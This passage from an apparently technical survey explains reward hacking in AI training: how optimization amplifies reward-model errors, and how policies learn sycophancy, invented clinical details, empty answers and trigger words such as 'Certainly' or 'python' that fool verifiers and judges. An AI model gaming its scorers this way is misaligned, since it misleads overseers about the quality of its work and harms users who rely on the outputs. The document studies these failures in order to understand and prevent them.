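| 1 | 15% | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 84% | 7.0 | 9.3 | −2.3 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 99% | 8.0 | 10.9 | −3.0 | 1.5 |

True value peaks near 0.46 at about λ = 0.75 and turns negative just above λ = 1.05. As λ increases, true value rises when Var(V) + Cov(V, X) is positive and falls when the sum is negative. In the base policy, Var(V) is 0.75 and Cov(V, X) is only −0.003, so true value rises almost as if the exploits did not exist. At λ = 0.75, the two terms are about 1.1 and −1.1, so they cancel. At λ = 1, they are 2.5 and −5.2, and true value is falling fast.

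The last column assumes that errors follow a bell curve with the same mean squared error, 0.26, and don't depend on true value. The results are nearly right at λ = 0.5, but at λ = 2 the average error comes out at about 0.5 instead of the actual 10.9. Also fitting the covariance of −0.003 would change the expected true value by less than 1%. The bell curve fails because it puts an error of 11 points more than 21 standard deviations from the mean. Such an error would never occur in practice under the bell curve, but it occurs here once in 10,000 outputs.

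The direction of an error matters as much as its size. Suppose the rare outputs had a score of −3 and a true value of 8 instead. The mean squared error would be the same, but optimization would make these excellent outputs rarer still, lowering the policy's average true value by at most 0.0008 points compared with the base policy.

Errors at the top of the score range also matter far more than errors lower down. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated the effect of scorers that misrank some outputs. A scorer that reversed the order of the best outputs looked acceptable under light optimization, but its results collapsed under heavy optimization. A scorer that ranked the top 10% correctly came close to the best possible results at moderate KL divergence, even though it misjudged the rest. Scores in their setup depend only on true value, so the setup cannot include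 an output like the exploit, which scores higher than other equally bad outputs.

Dandapanthula and colleagues computed the reweighting exactly for a real language model. They gave a 27-billion-parameter model trivia questions in which the user had stated a wrong answer, and allowed it only two replies, the correct answer and the user's. Before reweighting, the model chose the user's answer 3.1% of the time. The scorer was the same model, instructed to reward agreement with the user. Reweighting at λ = 4 raised the error rate to 37.7%. Because they biased the scorer deliberately, the result confirms the size of the amplification but doesn't show how often such biases arise.

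In a second experiment, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations. The scorer was a language model that judged completeness and gave credit for vital signs, so it overrated notes with invented ones. The team revised the scorer's instructions using eight labelled notes from the base policy, which rarely produced such notes. Over 128 training updates, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8%. A stronger language model's ratings of the notes fell from 0.651 to 0.563, although no physicians checked them.

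### Best-of-n on the same outputs

Best-of-n also reweights the base policy, but by rank. If F is the share of base outputs that score no higher than a given output, best-of-n multiplies that output's probability by about n · F^(n−1). With n = 1,000, an output at the 99th percentile becomes about 23 times less likely, while the highest-scoring outputs become up to 1,000 times more likely.

In the example, an exploit wins whenever the n draws include one, which has a 1% chance of happening at n = 100, 9.5% at n = 1,000 and 63% at n = 10,000. The winner's average true value is about 1.8 at n = 100, peaks at about 2.0 at a few hundred draws, and falls to 1.9 at n = 1,000 and −0.8 at n = 10,000. The fitted bell curve gives estimates of 1.9, 2.4 and 2.9 for this average at n = 100, 1,000 and 10,000. A developer who stopped at n = 100 would find the bell curve almost exactly right and might reasonably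 trust it at n = 10,000.

As in the 2022 scaling experiments, KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Best-of-1,000 has a divergence of about 5.9 nats, and 9.5% of its outputs are exploits. Exponential reweighting at λ = 1 has a divergence of only 1.4 nats, but 15% of its outputs are exploits and its average true value is much lower. Reweighting multiplies the exploit's probability by about 1,500, whereas best-of-n can multiply an output's probability by at most n. Wahi gives a smaller example in which a policy with a divergence of 0.013 nats has a larger average error than one with 0.28 nats, because the first shifts probability toward the overrated output and the second shifts it away.

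A finite sample can also miss rare exploits. Aouad and colleagues also tested their square-root formula on exponential reweighting, using a pool of 8,192 sampled responses for each prompt. Such a pool has a 44% chance of containing no example of an output that occurs once in 10,000 samples. Their smooth curves are therefore good evidence about common errors but weaker evidence about rare ones.

### What selection, training and prompts can reach

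The formula for π_λ describes an ideal optimum, but a real procedure can favour an exploit only after finding it. Wahi compares the outputs that three ways of optimizing against a scorer can reach: selecting among samples, updating a model's weights, and changing its prompt.

Selection can return only outputs that the base policy produced in n attempts. It carries nothing over between prompts, so any exploit has to be sampled again for each prompt. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied selection with a robot policy in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. They scored each candidate action with a physics simulation, added random noise to the object positions it predicted, and picked the highest-scoring action among those the simulation judged safe. The number of decisions in which the chosen action was actually unsafe rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75.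 Because the policy did not change during the experiment, selection alone caused the increase.

Across all 60 tasks and three kinds of scorer error, choosing among 75 candidates still raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for a perfect scorer. The errors hurt safety more, with violations falling from 10.3% to 9.1%, about a fifth of the reduction that the perfect scorer achieved.

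When a weight update reinforces one padded answer, it also makes padded answers to other prompts more likely, so the next round of samples contains more of them. A series of these small steps can lead to outputs that the base policy would almost never have produced, as long as each step raises the score a little. An exploit that can't be reached through such steps is harder to find, because training has to sample it by chance. A training run that samples 5,000 outputs has only a 39% chance of producing a one-in-10,000 output at least once.

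Adding a single line to a prompt can change many outputs at once. In a production system that Wahi describes, one automated edit made the model adopt the vocabulary that an AI judge preferred. The judge's pass rate for the model's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the model's precision in identifying defects did not change. Developers can read a prompt, unlike weights, but they can't tell from the text alone how the model's behaviour will change.

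None of the three methods, exponential reweighting, best-of-n and prompting, is always the safest. Wahi uses an invented example with five outputs, whose average true value is 0.31 under the base policy. When the scorer overrates two rare, poor outputs, exponential reweighting raises the average to about 0.67 and then lowers it to 0.40, while best-of-n raises it to about 0.68 and then lowers it to 0.10. A simulated prompt, which can shift the outputs only a limited distance along one fixed direction, ends at 0.60. When the scorer instead overrates the most common output, the same kind of prompt lowers the average to 0.04.

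None of this requires the model to intend to cheat. The weight exp(λU) depends only on the score, and best-of-n can select exploits most of the time even though the model writing the outputs never receives a score. A training algorithm raises the probability of samples that scored above average, without any information about why they did. A model that reasons about its scorer may produce exploits more often to begin with, and optimization then amplifies them from a higher starting probability.

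### Predicting which robot failures grow

If the reweighting formula describes training fairly well, we should be able to tell from the base policy's outputs which errors will become more common. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this on robots in *CriticHack*. They trained robot policies against Robometer, a reward model that uses camera frames to estimate whether a robot has done what it was instructed to do. In the main task, the robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Sometimes it opened the upper drawer instead, which the team called a wrong-object failure.

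Training on the reward model's scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points (from 17.2%) and the rate of wrong-object failures by 10.9 points (from 14.1%). A developer who watched only the success rate would have missed the rise in failures. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-object failures almost unchanged. The reward model had looked accurate before training because it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but this fell to 54% when the failure involved the wrong drawer.

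The scores on the initial policy's attempts explain the result. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61. The average across all attempts was only 0.32, because most achieved little and scored low. By the rule for shares, the logarithms of the success and wrong-object rates should at first grow at 0.32 and 0.29 per unit of λ, so both outcomes should become more common at a similar pace. Successes became about 1.6 times as common, and wrong-object failures about 1.8 times. In a related study that started from a different policy, the team followed individual attempts through training. Of the attempts that had previously failed in other ways, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures.

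In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block, with a decoy cube beside it. The initial policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the decoy replaced stacking the target. Decoy stacks therefore had to be compared with successful stacks rather than with all attempts. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted that decoy stacks would increase in one of three arrangements, where they scored 0.67 on average and correct stacks scored 0.55. Decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

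The pattern also appeared on a physical robot arm. In 120 trials per condition, wrong-drawer failures made up 8.3% of attempts by the initial policy, 24.2% after training against Robometer in simulation, and 10.0% after training on task completion.

The team applied the rule to nine sets of training runs, and it correctly predicted growth in five and no growth in four. They made these predictions before training, except in the two drawer studies that trained directly on Robometer's success score. Applying the rule requires judging which outcomes compete with each other, and a wrong judgement could reverse a prediction.

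Luo and colleagues tested the predicted size of the changes in a more restricted setup, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise inputs to an unchanging policy. Over 26 settings, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for successes. They set λ in each setting to match the score gain that training had reached, so these correlations test how a given amount of optimization shifts probability among outcomes, not how far training will go. In the two drawer runs where training concentrated on the highest-scoring inputs, wrong-object failures came to dominate and success fell, as the formula had predicted for strong optimization.

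Luo and colleagues treat the formula as a first approximation for training that changes all of a policy's weights. Such training can produce new behaviour that the scores from the initial policy's attempts don't cover.

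## Where large reward-model errors lie

The reweighting formula takes the scores as given, so to use it a developer has to know which kinds of output the reward model overrates. Because a reward model is a single function fitted to a limited set of comparisons, if it overrates a feature in one answer, it will tend to overrate it in others. Its largest errors come mainly from traits that merely accompany good answers, outputs unlike anything in the preference data, and outputs that someone has deliberately searched for. These sources differ in how easily ordinary training finds the errors, and accuracy on held-out pairs is a poor measure of the errors from any of them.

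### Traits that accompany good answers

A reward model has to infer quality from signs of it, and a worthless trait can be a sign. Suppose, as an invented example, that true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the text of an answer gives the reward model a reading of its true value with an independent error of the same size. Suppose also that list formatting has a correlation of 0.5 with true value in the preference data, because careful writers use more lists, although the lists themselves add nothing. With the amount of list formatting also measured in standard deviations, the most accurate score is

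U = 0.43 × reading + 0.29 × list formatting

This score ranks 77% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 75% for the best score that ignores lists, so a developer choosing between the two by held-out accuracy would pick the one that rewards lists. But when a policy adds lists without improving its answers, each standard deviation of extra formatting raises the score by 0.29 points. An answer of average quality with five standard deviations of extra formatting would typically outscore 97% of ordinary answers.

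OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case from ChatGPT. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

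The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced it to "Nerdy", an optional personality whose instructions called for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The instructions could explain part of this. To look for other causes, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with those words higher.

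That figure gives the direction of the tilt but not its size, and outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. But a policy in training can raise its score with any trait that goes along with playfulness, whether or not the reward was meant to encourage that trait.

The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. Training applied the reward only under the Nerdy instructions, yet creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred and that a feedback loop could strengthen it. Rewarding outputs that contain the habit makes the model produce it more often, and developers then use some of those outputs as examples for later models to imitate. The examples used for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins, gremlins and other creatures. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and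 filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality but still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress them.

This error emerged in ordinary training, without any attack. Users and employees noticed the problem, though no evaluation score had fallen and no training metric had jumped. Held-out accuracy would probably not have revealed it either, because few pairs would have differed in their mentions of goblins, and a single mention does little harm to an answer.

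Errors involving common traits are easier to measure. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that each pair differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They compared the choices of four reward models and three general-purpose language models with the majority view of three people, using 100 pairs for each trait. Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed more than half the time.

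All four reward models had trained on the same public collection of comparisons. In the 2,500 comparisons that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, when only one of the two answers used list formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and for jargon the figure was 54.4%. The reward models seem to have exaggerated such tendencies. In the rewritten pairs, the presence of a trait had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. However, a reward model can strongly prefer a trait without being wrong. The reward models chose the list version in 89.5% of pairs, but people also liked lists and disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. The reward models also chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, which was about 50% of the time, while the general-purpose models chose it roughly 75–85% of the time.

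Attempts to remove a bias can reverse it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them close to the best available, on school mathematics problems. The oldest model favoured wordy solutions. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, penalized wordiness so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Other biases remained. Accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the model could otherwise get right, the model scored agreement with the user above the correct answer 24% to 63% of the time.

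Both teams then reduced the biases and checked standard benchmarks. Bharadwaj and colleagues lowered disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, while scores on RewardBench, a widely used set of test pairs, barely changed. Fein and colleagues removed the internal signals associated with length, answer position and uncertainty, and average accuracy on the newer RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. If a benchmark score does not improve when such biases shrink, developers cannot use it to detect them.

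An error can even raise a reward model's measured accuracy on held-out pairs. Shapira and colleagues trace sycophancy to annotators who favour answers that agree with the user. If the same annotators label the held-out pairs, a reward model scores higher by reproducing their bias.

Ordinary training easily finds errors of this kind because the base policy already produces the trait in varying amounts. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports an ordinary reinforcement learning run in which the reward model overrated apologies, and the policy kept producing them until training collapsed. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), policies trained mainly for harmlessness refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, while a second one, kept out of training, penalized them.

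Correcting for one trait can also push training toward another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter language model against a reward model while deducting points for length. Under the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. The team explains that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already score poorly. The penalty clearly caused the loss of accuracy, though some of the loss may come simply from the answers being shorter.

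### Outputs unlike the preference data

Fitting a reward model to comparisons constrains its scores only on outputs like those compared. Elsewhere, the score depends on how the fitted function happens to extend. Suppose, in another invented example, that an answer containing x examples has a true value of

V = x − x²/20

An answer's value rises with the number of examples up to ten, then falls back to zero at twenty. The preference data contain equal numbers of answers with each count from zero to six, and the reward model can represent only straight lines. The best fit is U = 0.25 + 0.7x, where U is the predicted value and x is the number of examples. Within the data, its error is never more than 0.25 points and it ranks every pair correctly, so its held-out accuracy is 100%. But it gives an answer with twenty examples 14.25 points, when that answer is worth zero.

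More comparisons of the same kind would not help, because the line already fits those answers as well as any line can. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the same point about reward models in general. If a reward model cannot represent human judgement exactly, the version that best fits the starting policy's outputs stops being the best fit for the policy's outputs as the policy changes, even with unlimited data.

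A more flexible reward model has a different problem, because many functions can fit the comparisons equally well. The choice among them depends partly on the pretrained language model the reward model was built from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied how ten leading reward models, built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, scored one-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work had found that a Gemma-based reward model gave its top scores to variants of "Love", while a Llama-based one from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, gave its top scores to variants of "Freedom".

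Similarly, among the ten models, those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher, and those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the word probabilities of the pretrained models, before any preference training. The difference persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data. Neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is a mistake, but the preference labels clearly did not determine the score of a one-word answer. Where labels leave a score undetermined, nothing in the training data prevents a large error.

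Many of the exploits that training reaches lie far from the starting policy's outputs. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to compress each output into features that matter for human preference, then measured distances between outputs using those features. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the outputs that exploited the reward model were distant outliers, while normal outputs of the optimized policy stayed close to the starting distribution. The team used GPT-4 to identify the exploits, so any that also fooled GPT-4 would be missing. Not every exploit is an outlier, since the robots that opened the wrong drawer had often done so before training.

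Held-out pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs, so they contain few outputs from these distant regions. Lamparth and colleagues prove a broader limit on testing. They construct four base policies and apply the same bias correction to the same reward model in each case. Any score computed on a fixed set of test outputs is identical across the four cases, even if the tester knows every true value, but optimization leads to different outcomes. True value improves in two cases and fails to improve in the other two, and in one case of each pair some other bias also shifts. Adding outputs from the optimized policies to the test makes it possible to distinguish the cases. The proof establishes that such cases exist but doesn't show that they are common.

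The choice of test prompts also affects how well a reward model's accuracy predicts policy quality. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared reward models by the quality of the policies they trained. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was negatively correlated with that quality, and accuracy on the prompts used in training predicted it better.

In the straight-line case, ordinary training could reach the error by small steps, because each additional example earns another 0.7 points long after more examples stop helping. If no path of rising scores leads to an overrated region, finding it may take a deliberate search.

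### Outputs found by deliberate search

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, compared a dedicated attack with ordinary training. For the attack, they trained a language model to write answers that the target reward model scored above average and a second reward model scored very low. For the comparison, they optimized a policy against the target for three times as many steps as had given the best results. An attempt succeeded if the target scored the answer above an alternative that human judges considered better. The success rates for three of the top models on RewardBench were:

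| Target reward model | Ordinary training, continued too long | Dedicated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron 340B | 18% | 79% |

The first target reward model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, the second to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. All three had high benchmark accuracy despite these weaknesses. In a separate test with a gold reward model as the judge, the attack succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 8% for ordinary training. Bukharin and colleagues noted that the over-optimized policy often still wrote good answers, with small quirks such as too much formatting. The attack can miss errors that both reward models share, so these rates don't measure all the weaknesses.

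A reward model can survive a dedicated attack and still fail under ordinary training, despite what this comparison might suggest. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) found such a case among process reward models, which score each step of a worked solution instead of only the final answer. The paper tested them under three levels of pressure.

The first level involved no optimization. The team edited existing mathematics solutions and measured how the edits changed the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, from two 7-billion-parameter models, one from Skywork and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. Rewording or padding a solution changed its score by less than 0.1 in most cases. The models were much less reliable at detecting errors. Inserting a false assumption lowered the Qwen model's score by an average of 0.78 but the Skywork model's by only 0.15. Deleting the question lowered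 the scores by just 0.07 and 0.20. The team also paired solutions with the wrong question. According to the paper's main text, Skywork's model was better at penalizing the mismatch, but the averages in the appendix indicate that Qwen's was better.

At the second level, Tiwari and colleagues searched for up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. They guided the search with the models' gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the score. The average score from a smaller Skywork model, with 1.5 billion parameters, rose from 0.24 to 0.95. Adding the same tokens to eight flawed solutions from the next year's competition raised that model's average from 0.31 to 0.92. The tokens were mostly mathematical connecting words, such as "Therefore", and formatting. The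 larger Skywork model's score rose only from 0.29 to 0.35, and the Qwen model's score fell from 0.66 to 0.44 with 100 added tokens.

The third level was ordinary reinforcement learning. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on AIME problems, with a process reward model's score as the only reward. With the small Skywork model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With the Qwen model, the score reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy's entire answer to every problem was one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step.

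Tiwari and colleagues also tested how much of the gain against the small Skywork model came from style. When they reworded the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics, the average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy averaged 0.246, so style accounted for about 43% of the gain. Accuracy was so low that little of the rest can have come from sound reasoning.

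The Qwen model resisted the token search but failed completely under ordinary training. Both results follow from its scoring rule, which gives a solution the score of its worst step. Added tokens cannot make up for a bad step, but an answer with no mathematical steps scores high because nothing in it is wrong. Training could produce such answers, while the token search could only add text to a flawed solution. Resisting an attack is therefore evidence only about the kinds of output that the attack can produce. The training test was also severe, because a policy this small had few ways to score well on such hard problems without exploiting the reward model. The result does not show how often a stronger policy would fail in the same way.

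A test made up of worked solutions would be unlikely to reveal this weakness, because it would probably include no empty answers. The same problem affects language models that accept or reject an answer by comparing it with a reference solution. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered it when an ordinary training run collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The policy had begun to write only the empty opening of a solution, and the judge kept accepting it.

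The team then tested a range of judges on answers with no real content. Some judges almost never accepted them, while others accepted them most of the time, and leading commercial models of the period also accepted some. Larger judges were often more vulnerable. Having a judge reason first, or taking the majority of several verdicts, did not reliably help. Agreement on ordinary answers was again a poor predictor of these errors. One specialized judge tied for the highest agreement with GPT-4o, but on one benchmark it accepted some empty answers more than 10% of the time.

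Zhao et al. and Tiwari et al. worked with different kinds of scorer, but ordinary training led to almost the same exploit in both cases, likely because the exploit is so easy to reach. Language models often begin a solution with a stock opening, so a policy only has to stop early to produce the exploit. Gibberish in the middle of a long answer is much further from what a policy normally writes, so the policy is less likely to produce it during training.

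## Which errors training exploits and which it leaves alone

The cleanest comparisons of random with systematic error come from tasks with checkable answers, such as arithmetic and programming. A program called a verifier marks each answer right or wrong, and the language model trains on those marks, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Experimenters who know the correct answers can observe both the proxy reward and the true value, each of which is 0 or 1. A false positive, where the verifier accepts a wrong answer, is an error of +1. A false negative, where it rejects a correct one, is an error of −1. The experimenters can add errors at a chosen rate and decide whether those errors depend on what the model writes.

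### Randomly flipped rewards

Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, purely at random. Correct answers then score 0.6 points higher on average, so training still makes them more common, only more slowly. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this gap into a general criterion:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Rad and colleagues analysed group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm that samples several answers to each question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, and training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage. In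 the simplest version of their model, the share of wrong answers, p, changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Only the sign of J determines the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers die out, and if it is negative, they take over. At zero the rewards carry no information and nothing systematic happens.

Noise therefore affects how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. By the same equation, raising both error rates from 20% to 40% makes removing the last few wrong answers take about 3.7 times as long. When Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with deliberately added noise, accuracy rose when J was above zero and fell when J was below zero.

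Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) studied noisy rewards in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* because developers who train with reward models cannot avoid them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, reports their main result. When they flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% without flips. At 50% flips, where J is zero, the model learned nothing.

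Other results showed less tolerance. In the same experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed at 30% flips, although J was still 0.4. The survey also reports that Plesner and colleagues measured a loss of less than 2 points when they flipped all the rewards for up to 15% of questions, but 3.0 to 4.7 points when they flipped the rewards for just 10% of individual answers. Cai and colleagues found that uncorrected noise damaged abilities outside the training task, and one model's score on a science benchmark fell from 73.9 to 43.9. They recovered the lost performance on the training task by correcting the updates. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that this correction amounts to a change in learning rate, so the loss again looks like delay.

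Under a KL penalty, random errors can permanently lower accuracy instead of only slowing training. With random errors, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the base policy's odds of a correct answer by exp(λJ), where λ is again the optimization pressure. If the base policy is right 20% of the time and λ is 5, a perfect verifier raises accuracy to 97%. A verifier with J = 0.2 raises it to only 40%, and longer training doesn't help. This may partly explain why random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model, in experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, which used a KL penalty and a fixed training budget. According to Gupta and Joshi, the loss may also be partly due to those experiments omitting clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update.

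Zhu and Kang reached the harshest verdict, that noisy data is destructive to RLVR, but their noise was not random. They replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had given, so the verifier rewarded exactly the mistakes the model was prone to. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when a tenth of the references were wrong and by 9.8 when all of them were meant to be. (About 16% of these "wrong" answers later proved correct.)

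The results showing that training tolerates noise also call for caution because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. One of these models gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. When shown the first 60% of each problem, it completed 54.6% of them word for word or nearly so, which suggests it had seen the test before. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards helped. A high score after noisy training on this benchmark may partly reflect what the model already knew.

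### Planted errors on an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors directly. Their task was adding and subtracting decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which they chose because a correct verifier improves the models a great deal and every answer can have an exact check. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, each with four answers to each of 64 new questions. In some runs they flipped rewards at random. In others they gave the verifier a trigger, a property of the answer that always set off the same mistake. They then measured accuracy on 500 fresh questions:

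| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
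| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, as Rad and colleagues predicted, although OLMo finished 13.5 points lower when the verifier rejected half its correct answers. Systematic false negatives also caused little more than delay, because a model can learn to avoid whatever triggers them. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, which at the start included nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that confused the language detector, and both then learned arithmetic.

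Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted near misses, the false-positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every answer in a group then earned the same reward, so the advantages were zero and learning plateaued. The "Certainly" error also led to a plateau, with models learning to open with "Certainly!" and then doing mostly correct arithmetic. With the "python" error, they learned to write code they couldn't run and follow it with an arbitrary number.

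A model that plateaus keeps far more of its ability than one that collapses. With 16 attempts at each question, the Qwen model trained on "Certainly" found the right answer at least once for 90% of them, against 91% for the model trained without errors. It could still do the arithmetic, but less reliably. The model trained on "python" found the right answer at least once for only 4% of the questions.

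The initial error rates don't predict these results. At the start of training, a verifier that accepts half of all wrong answers at random has a much higher false-positive rate than one that accepts "python", which the models seldom wrote. Another comparison halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, keeping only the part above or only the part below the correct number. The verifier then made strictly fewer mistakes, but the models ended up worse, especially OLMo. A model is most likely to land inside a symmetric range by aiming at the correct number, but in a one-sided range that number is at the edge, so the model does better by aiming too high or too low, depending on which half was kept.

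The main pattern held for three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But addition is a simple task and the team chose the triggers, so these runs show that the pattern can occur but don't measure how often real verifiers cause it.

### Trigger frequency and conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage to explain why one word caused a plateau and another caused a collapse. It is the average advantage, computed with a correct verifier, of the answers that contain the trigger. When it is positive, answers with the trigger tend to be better than the model's other answers to the same question.

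They then tried about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, one training run each, on OLMo. Every phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
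| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Rewarded phrases that tend to appear in good answers spread whether they start out common or rare, and accuracy levels off. A rewarded phrase that tends to appear in bad answers causes collapse if it starts out common. The model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions and never answering. If the phrase starts out rarer, as "let me verify" did, it fades away harmlessly while the model learns to give correct answers.

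The collapses are surprising because the verifier in these runs accepted every correct answer. J therefore could not go below zero, so by Rad and colleagues' criterion accuracy should not have fallen. The reweighting formula also predicts no fall, because correct answers had the highest possible score and exponential reweighting cannot lower the probability of a top-scoring output. Rad and colleagues assume that the verifier treats all wrong answers alike, which is not true when there is a trigger. But the reweighting formula's failure must come from the way real training departs from the ideal optimum the formula describes.

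Gradient updates probably favour what a model already does often. Rad and colleagues prove that when several kinds of correct solution earn the same reward, GRPO converges on the one that was most common at the start. A verifier that accepts "python" gives an answer containing code the same reward as a correct one. The same habit of writing code also earns that reward on every question, whereas the model has to work out each sum separately. This would explain why frequency matters so much, and why a trigger that earns only the same reward as the correct answer can still replace it.

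A trigger that is rewarded less reliably is much less dangerous. When "python" earned the reward only 80% of the time, training slowed badly but did not fully collapse, and Qwen's accuracy fell for about 100 steps before recovering. At 50%, neither model exploited the trigger. This fits the rule for shares, since a trigger rewarded half the time scores below average once more than half of all answers earn the reward. Some triggers are also hard for a model to produce. When the verifier accepted any answer of a certain length, the false-positive rate usually stayed below 30%, though it rose higher when the accepted length was close to the model's usual length.

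The same error can have different effects on different starting models. A smaller Qwen model already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so this trigger had no effect. Rewarding near misses had caused only a plateau before, but it made this model's accuracy fall at every tolerance except the smallest.

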